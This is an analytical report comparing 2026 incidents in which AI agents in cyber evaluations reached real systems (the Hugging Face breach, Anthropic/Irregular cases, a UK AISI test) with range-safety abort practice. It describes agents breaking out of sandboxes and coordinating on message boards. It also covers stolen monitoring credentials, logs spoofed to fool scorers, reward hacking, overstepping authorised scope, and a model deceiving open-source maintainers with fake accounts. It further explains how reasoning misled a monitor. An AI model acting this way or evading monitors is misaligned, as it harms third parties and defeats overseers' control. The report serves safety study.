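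A mistaken stop would have wasted some computing time and delayed the evaluation, which is closer to a needless cease-fire on a rifle range than to the loss of a rocket. The staff could therefore have stopped the run first and investigated afterwards. Stopping it would not by itself have prevented the July breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs. But someone would then have had to decide what needed to change before the evaluation could restart.

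The agents used the package service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and unauthorised programs, which showed that someone or something had taken control of the service. They opened a security incident at 19:50 (all times are UTC), took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

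OpenAI had repaired the flaw but not dealt with the agents' tendency to look for flaws. The leaders of the response did not recognise the importance of the message board, although one team had seen it in May and responders had noted it on 27 June. OpenAI found a cause before it resumed, as an Army unit does after a stray round, but the same agents could search the rebuilt service for another way out.

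The table counts days from 11 July, when agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face.

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response | Days from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet | A team noticed at around this time | 46 before |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym | Staff advised that the run need not stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over the package service | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it | 6 before |
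| 7 July | Repairs were in place | Cyber evaluations resumed | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access | None | 3 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | None | 0 to 2 after |
| 19 July | A tool detected unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping runs | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach | Staff finished blocking new launches | 9 after |

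Twenty-two days passed between the decision not to stop the run in June and the first attempt to stop the evaluation in July.

### The breach

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents that joined the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. The earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 on 7 July. According to OpenAI's records, an agent reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, so the repaired isolation may have held for only about three hours of renewed testing.

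The agents got into Hugging Face 76 and a half hours after they first accessed the internet. On 9 July, they took control of a test environment that a customer had set up on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base. On 10 July, they found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. At 04:38 on 11 July, agents obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. Credentials from that data were on their message board 26 minutes later. By the end, agents had run commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

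The agents left customers' work mostly alone. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to hold tasks and solutions from ExploitGym and a similar evaluation, according to Hugging Face's technical account (quoted in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write that account, noticed that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). Nothing outside the agents enforced this restraint.

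Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI system that sorts the company's security data flagged the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) adds that several security tools had produced signals, but nobody connected them in time. The worst of the attack happened on a weekend. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours after agents first obtained internal data. By then, the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

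Hugging Face's staff also had trouble investigating the attack. They first gave the attack logs to commercial AI models, but safeguards like those OpenAI had removed for its test blocked much of the work because it involved real attack code. The staff then switched to an open-weight Chinese model on their own computers.

A large share of the agents stopped before Hugging Face acted. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of those on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks some outside process killed them, but does not know what it was. The remaining agents kept going for another day and a half. A stop that misses some agents may therefore do little more than slow an attack.

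### Eight days without an alarm

OpenAI's monitoring did not connect any of this to the company's own agents while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 on 19 July, more than eight days after the breach began, and concerned agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover the breach if the agents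 had not also attacked its own systems.

Responders began stopping runs at 17:37 on 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. They presumably spent part of that time working out what the alert meant, while the agents continued to operate. At 14:43 the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, some of which belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 15:59 they broke out onto the machine that hosted the package service, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. At 17:34 an agent captured a flag by solving its task as the evaluators had intended.

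The theft of the monitoring credentials is the most worrying item on that list. OpenAI does not report that agents interfered with its monitoring, but they had obtained credentials for a system that the responders depended on. A rocket avoids that weakness by having a separate flight termination system.

### What stopping took

Agents had created accounts, programs and message stores that could outlast the runs, so ending the runs was not enough. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of programs that agents had started. They also removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

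The staff then blocked ExploitGym from running. To close the routes out, they initially denied every research sandbox outbound access and eventually removed the package service from the research environment. They also began rebuilding the affected computers, database and storage from scratch.

By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the research model's family was shut down, and they had locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 29 July, ten days after the stop began, they found another saved version of a model from the family still in light use and shut that down too. A range always knows how many rockets it has in the air, but an AI company may have to search for every running copy of a model before it can shut them all down.

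### What one run left for the next

The rebuild in early July erased the message board, but the research model retained what it had learned. OpenAI had trained the model in the weeks when agents were using that board, and its later review found that training had reinforced unauthorised communication. On 8 July, agents used a different method to build new boards in the rebuilt service. The first post on the main board asked for help with a task that the posting agent had concluded was impossible. METR found that, three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

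Some agents deliberately handed their work on to others. About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's notes and received a file of findings and unfinished projects. It later gave other agents hundreds of assignments.

The most serious case of agents using what an earlier run had left behind involved two different models. On 13 July, agents stole a key that could be used to create administrator credentials for the package service. On 19 July, in a separate run, agents using a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, and used them to regain administrator access without repeating the original attack. Range safety has no equivalent problem, because nothing left over from a destroyed rocket helps the next one leave its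 corridor. After an agent run, testers have to find and remove what it has stored before they start another, or the new agents may build on the earlier ones' progress.

Shared material also affects estimates of how often rare behaviour will occur. These estimates treat each run as independent, which is wrong once one agent can tell the others what it has found. About 1,200 agents used the main board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

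### Why the agents did it

Some of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to join the board.

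Training had also rewarded similar tricks. In one exercise, OpenAI told an agent to make a social media post show a particular time, but gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time directly and received its reward. Earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend is called reward hacking. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

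Hugging Face believed the agents had come to steal the solutions, but METR thinks their main aim was to learn how the scoring program worked. Agents had discovered within hours how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, but they had also read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. An AI model classified the agents and METR did not check its work in detail, so the small difference between those counts means little.

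OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents seem to have understood the limits of the test. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." OpenAI reports that another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents on shared tasks, and thinks this carried over to agents that should have been working alone. A few agents refused to take part, but METR found that ethical doubts very rarely limited what the agents did.

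OpenAI also points to the missing safeguards. In later experiments, its production instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. If the number of agents joining the attack had fallen in the same proportion, seven would have joined instead of 700. Even that reduction might not have prevented the breach, because it took only one agent to find the first way into Hugging Face.

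OpenAI calls the episode an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. This is hard to accept, because agents had been leaving each other notes in several training runs since May, and impossible tasks were a known feature of the evaluation. The combination may have been unexpected, but OpenAI had seen each part of it before the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

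### OpenAI's new rules for stopping

The incident prompted Anthropic to review its own evaluations and OpenAI to change how it monitors and stops its evaluations. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read models' written reasoning and actions in much of its other work, but they did not cover the ExploitGym runs. It is now extending this system and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.

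OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. This may be the most important change, because staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they seem to have needed one to stop it. The time-out rule that ended Electron's first flight worked in much the same way. The drawback, as that flight shows, is that some healthy runs will stop because nobody could clear them in time.

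On 19 July, if the 12:03 alert had been severe enough to trigger the rule, the pause would have come by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. The rule might have done less on 11 July. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from that day, by noze's count, or about 320 an hour. If it took 30 minutes to notify someone and another 30 to decide, roughly 320 actions could have happened before a pause. The first stolen Hugging Face credentials reached the message board in less than 30 minutes.

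OpenAI is therefore working on automatic termination for cases in which nobody answers a page. This was still in development when the company published its plan on 26 August, as were tools to halt every run of a given evaluation, task or type of agent at once. Those tools should prevent another search for forgotten copies. OpenAI has also promised to define who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It has not said whether those people will be independent of the researchers who want the results.

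Monitors need trustworthy records. METR found that in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had made the log show one command while another ran. These were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. Their written reasoning usually revealed what they were doing, which is a reason to monitor it. But a monitor that relied only on the command log could be wrong, much as the public map of the Ariane 5 flight was when it switched to the rocket's own data.

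Outsiders have had little chance to judge the new arrangements. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards, the company's response and its planned remedies, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Everything the public knows about the June decision comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI studied this incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. Agents also entered the Modal customer's test environment almost two days before they reached Hugging Face, so a page one day ahead could have come too late for that customer. A page would only have brought the matter to someone's attention, and the alert on 27 June had already done that.

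## Anthropic and Irregular, 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, Anthropic checked whether its own models had ever reached the internet during a cyber evaluation. It began the review on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts the same day, and immediately stopped all its cyber evaluations, before it had confirmed any harm. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April, about three months before the evaluations stopped. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

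### An open connection

The evaluations were capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment did have access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither explains whose job it was to check the connection. OpenAI's agents had exploited flaws in a package service to get out, whereas Claude used a route that was already open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction noting that the models did not "escape".

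The hazard zone was the whole public internet, though the testers believed it was the simulated network. Before a launch, a missile range uses radar to check that its corridor is clear. The equivalent here would have been to try to reach an outside website from every machine in the environment. This check has to include the machines the agent is supposed to break into, because in at least two cases the route to the internet ran through them.

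The false statement in the prompt made the problem worse because cyber ranges often contain realistic details, so an agent that trusts the prompt may mistake a real website for part of the exercise. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. Before July, it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A random sample of 1% would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs. For a 95% chance, the sample would have had to cover 39% of the transcripts.

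### Three incidents in six runs

Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and attacked the same company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the scenario, in which a malicious employee tries to reach sensitive data at a medium-sized company. Irregular normally checks that its invented company names do not belong to anyone, but this time it missed a little-known real domain. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude spent about 1,800 actions on the simulated target without finding the flag, then came across the real company's website. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. The attack ended when the company's server stopped responding.

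Claude recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on each time. Anthropic later replayed parts of the closely studied run and asked the model about its target. In 89% of cases it answered that the company was real, and in 75% that it had permission to be there. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted, though it had hardly considered the question during the run.

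In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to get into the company's live database.

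Claude was targeting a fictional company but hit businesses it did not know existed. The hazard zone included anyone who installed the package, so nobody could have drawn it beforehand. Publishing the package was as irreversible as firing a shot, because removing it from PyPI did nothing about the copies that had already run. PyPI's checks and the recipients' precautions, which the testers had not arranged, probably limited the harm.

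Claude first reached the real internet at about its 30th action and published the package at about its 1,400th. In between, it tried one email provider after another and looked for money to buy the phone number it needed to open an account. The runs in these incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. If the actions were evenly spaced, the testers had at least seven hours in which a simple abort criterion, such as any contact with an outside system, would have prevented the harm.

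An unreleased research model caused the third incident. Its target was configured to run for only 24 hours and shut down while the model was still working, so the model searched for the missing machine. After a long series of tests, it decided that the internet it could see was a complete replica, and it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it noticed the name of a real company and concluded that the target was out of scope.

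This was the only one of the three models that stopped its attack after recognising a real target, about 470 actions after it had started breaking in. In July, Anthropic saw the decision as a hopeful sign about newer models. It then replayed the run from that moment, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the same reasoning carried over from each action to the next, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. By comparison, a rocket's termination equipment in the strictest class has to work 999 times in 1,000.

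### A stop command that failed

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a group of transcripts that its first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's, which made the task impossible. It recognised this and tried to end the task with a command, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the program that ran the evaluation.

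The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also kept working and eventually broke into a third party's machine, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information. Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the others because the model tried to quit, but it may be the worst of the four as a failure of test equipment. Starship's destruct command at least took effect eventually. In this case, the agent itself requested the stop, and testing the command once before the evaluation would probably have revealed the fault.

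A working way to quit the task might also have prevented the third incident. When Anthropic replayed that run with a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, the research model always used it within four turns of finding its target gone. When the replay started later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The command seems to work best before an agent has settled on another plan.

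| Model | Whom it reached | What ended the run or attack |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | A third party, including one person's data | The model used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with the fictional target's name | The company's server stopped responding, in the run studied most closely |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems and a security company's database | The session timed out |
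| Internal research model | One company's systems | The model stopped its own attack |

No tester stopped any of these attacks, because neither company knew about the open connection until late July. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cyber attacks. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

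### One environment, several developers

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but one attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, and found and used credentials for the site. Irregular has found no effect beyond the site's own data.

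Irregular attributes all of the companies' disclosures to one underlying issue, which it traces to a single scenario. That fits the OpenAI case and the Opus 4.7 runs, where the name clash sent models to a real site, but not Anthropic's other incidents, because Anthropic reports that each of its first three came from a different scenario. The name clash looks like one of several ways the open connection did harm. Three AI developers relied on one company's test environment, so a mistake there exposed all of them, much as a shared battery would undermine a rocket's duplicate termination equipment.

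Irregular describes working conditions that made mistakes easier to make. It runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often hundreds of turns into a run. Ordinary security monitors don't help much because they flag most of what an agent does in a test where its job is to attack.

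That problem applies to judging an agent's actions, and much less to monitoring its connection. If a sandbox is supposed to be sealed, any traffic to an outside address is a reason to stop the run, however innocent the agent's purpose. Irregular wants controlled internet access in some tests for realism, and monitoring those would be harder. It has disabled the scenario and is setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also recommends rechecking invented names before each run, because people register new domains all the time.

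Irregular believes the incident reveals little about any particular model. The real site lacked several common protections, so it was easy for most leading models to exploit.

### How Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic also put most of the blame on the set-up at first. In July, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the program that runs the agent; in an alignment failure, the model itself behaves in ways its developers do not want. On this view, Claude attacked real systems because it believed, perhaps reasonably, that they were simulated.

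By 31 August, Anthropic was describing both a security failure and two alignment problems, and on 9 September it published a full reassessment. It calls the alignment problems biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

The best evidence of bias comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run without the preceding history, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly concluded this after 1% of its actions. Early on, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it persuaded itself that the internet was simulated and never seriously reconsidered.

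Anthropic found evidence of recklessness by changing what the model saw. It replayed the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. In about 88% of replays, up from 11%, the model then acknowledged that the target might be real, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as it had before. The model abandoned that route every time only when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

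A sincere mistake about the simulation therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. The correction deserves some credit, since it reflects worse on Anthropic's product than the July account did. However, the replays are imperfect evidence, because they start from transcripts in which the model has often already misbehaved and because Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the results.

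Anthropic also built simulated tests to compare its models. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task was outside the permitted scope, and Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system. In another, a model could not finish an ordinary coding task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag test | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
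|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Anthropic's two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, as the company stresses, but both took harmful actions more often than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs. The capture-the-flag results are stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that the models are steadily improving. With 150 runs, the two-point gap between the newest models could easily be due to chance.

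The percentages are also poor forecasts of what would happen in a real evaluation, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also expressed the correct belief that something about the situation was fake.

Anthropic did not find a single cause, but it identified one decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on some deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The second, trained without those tasks, scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now calls omitting those tasks a mistake.

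Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, but the reassessment changed what testers can expect if isolation fails. In July, it was reasonable to hope that a model would stop once it realised its target was real. The later experiments showed that some models continue after realising this, or avoid reaching that conclusion at all.

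METR agreed to independently investigate all four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, much longer than METR had at OpenAI, and can be extended. It also allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information.

### The August controls

Before the incidents, Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. By the end of August, the UK AI Security Institute had also reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in its own tests. On 31 August, Anthropic published a set of practices and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. Anthropic follows the same practices, and internal and external cyber evaluations have resumed under them.

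By default, an evaluation should run in a sandbox that connects only to the service running the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close human supervision and with no internet access. Anthropic recommends doing this inside a second sandbox. The second sandbox matters because testers are asking the model to break out of the first.

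Testers should also confirm that each task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for a way around it. OpenAI's evaluation had the same problem. But a check at the start would not have been enough for two of Anthropic's incidents, because the research model's target shut down after 24 hours and the early Opus 4.6 disabled its own target. The harness would also need to check the target during the run and end the run if the target disappeared.

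The prompt should list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the agent has no access. If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but a claim would be false and might mislead the agent.

Instructions can become less effective during a long run. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope just before one of Mythos 5's harmful actions, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three model turns separated the reminder from the action, it stopped only 40% of the time. These reminders came in the middle of an attack, so an instruction given at the start might work better, but a run of almost 1,900 actions gives the agent a lot of time to drift from it.

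### Blocking an action before it runs

Anthropic's own evaluations now have a monitor that checks each command before the harness runs it, so it can act before any harm occurs. If the monitor detects an aggressive attempt to probe or escape the test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the command, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI allows its staff 30 minutes to clear an alert. That may be short enough to limit a long intrusion, but a harmful package could reach other people's computers in that time.

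Anthropic's monitor provides the kind of lock that the bomb release at Udairi Range lacked. It also sets the abort line at the edge of the sandbox rather than at signs of harm. Mythos 5 would have crossed that line more than 1,300 actions before it published its package.

Ending the task is important because an agent can try another command after one is blocked. Anthropic ran a different monitor on the incident transcripts, one that it uses in a coding product and that normally lets the agent continue after a block. That monitor would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the research model's. In replays, Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks. If each of the research model's actions had an independent 7% chance of being blocked, and the first block ended the run, the model would have been stopped within 50 actions about 97% of the time, but it could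 still have done something irreversible before then.

Under such a strict rule, a false alarm can end a harmless run. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, a run of 2,000 actions has an 18% chance of being stopped this way. That would lower the model's score, and the people who need the results might want a less sensitive monitor, much as the owners of healthy rockets might want a longer time-out.

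An agent's reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through another of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, and that monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. It had classified the activity as harmless because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

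Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve this, since the same monitor caught the research model's attack only because the model had put the harm into words. Two monitors, one of which never saw the agent's reasoning, would probably miss less than either would alone. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them after the incidents, when it already knew what to look for.

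Some evaluations may still need the internet. For those, Anthropic plans to work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope.

### The October disclosure

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases, from evaluations and its employees' own use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than the four earlier incidents.

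In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and had seen someone matching a description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the fields for a name and contact details blank. Any visitor can fill in the form, so a monitor that looks for attacks or sandbox escapes could easily miss a tip like this. The police cannot recover any time they spend on a false lead.

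Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This makes some tests less realistic, but a monitor no longer has to recognise every harmful use of an ordinary website.

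## The UK AI Security Institute, 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations took action against real people and organisations. One spent more than a day trying to get harmful code into a stranger's software. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, which meant they could reach strangers without leaving their sandbox. By contrast, OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, and Irregular left a connection open by mistake. AISI has found no resulting harm, largely because people outside the institute were careful.

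### Why AISI allowed internet access

AISI's cyber tests allowed open internet access as standard for realism, although the institute already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

According to OpenAI, the agents' instructions named the simulated networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. The instructions did not cover the rest of the internet. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* quotes AISI admitting that it had not "explicitly told" the agents what they must not do there. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

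AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It doesn't explain its original reasoning, but a weaker agent probably could not have done much with an internet connection. It might have downloaded the wrong program or sent a website unwanted requests, but it would have struggled to invent several people and argue with a stranger in their names. The hazard zone had always been the whole internet, and only the agents' abilities had changed. The Army redrew its danger zones when it adopted a rifle bullet that travelled farther, but AISI tested stronger models under access rules it had chosen for weaker ones.

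AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour this severe. Willison (2026) found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had switched off the cyber filters and left the network open. The evaluation also began four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. That breach started with a flaw in OpenAI's isolation, which AISI may have thought irrelevant to its own set-up, but it also showed what agents might do once online.

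### Ten runs out of 122

The evaluation compared an existing cyber range with a new one. In each run, an agent had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. AISI tested seven models and later found 19 out-of-scope actions. The table combines AISI's figures with the number of affected Mythos 5 runs from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

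| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in about one run in five. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally likely to go out of scope, Mythos 5 would have accounted for at least nine of the ten out-of-scope runs less than 2% of the time.

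That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they were not. One Mythos 5 agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It deliberately exposed its account's login details so that they could use them, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public. OpenAI could rebuild the package service where its agents had stored messages, but AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what its agents had left there.

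The actions also varied in seriousness. GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, but the set-up did not work and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it. In six of the eight less serious Mythos 5 runs, the model repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI says no agent attacked its systems or tried to break out of the sandbox, so it presumably doesn't count the evaluation computer as one of its systems.

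### The attack on an open-source project

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods first and failed. It then searched GitHub for software that the simulated network might be using and chose a project that had nothing to do with the test. It proposed a change to the project that looked like a bug fix but contained harmful code. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that the real target is expected to install.

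A member of the public became suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malware. Even this test briefly gave the agent access to that environment, according to Willison. The agent denied the accusation and used a second fake account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. It later admitted to an "honest mistake" and claimed to have corrected it, while trying to add harmful code again. It also used invented names to email the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The maintainers never accepted the change.

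AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. According to iTnews, the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably real, but it still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

The public timeline of this run covers 34.5 hours. XenoSpectrum reports that the attack continued until the agent used up its token budget, which would mean that AISI's staff did not stop the most serious attack in their evaluation.

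Other people limited the damage. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's later study of the incident, publishes the agent's working notes, which record that GitHub instantly suspended its first two accounts. The third account survived, so the only remaining protection was the maintainers and a suspicious stranger. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

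On a missile range, this would be like fishing boats seeing the wreckage coming and steering clear. The range could report that nobody was hurt, but it could not credit its own precautions. The good outcome is also weak evidence that the next attack would fail. If maintainers rejected nine in ten such changes, five attempts would still have a 41% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### Days to notice, an hour to stop

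On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. OpenAI's responders had taken more than five and a half hours to begin stopping runs. Later that day, AISI disabled all access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, as Out-Law reports.

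The out-of-scope actions had begun on 25 July, so the alert came between two and three and a half days after the first of them. Agents then had at most one more hour to act. Halving the time to the alert would therefore have saved at least a day, compared with at most 30 minutes from halving AISI's response time.

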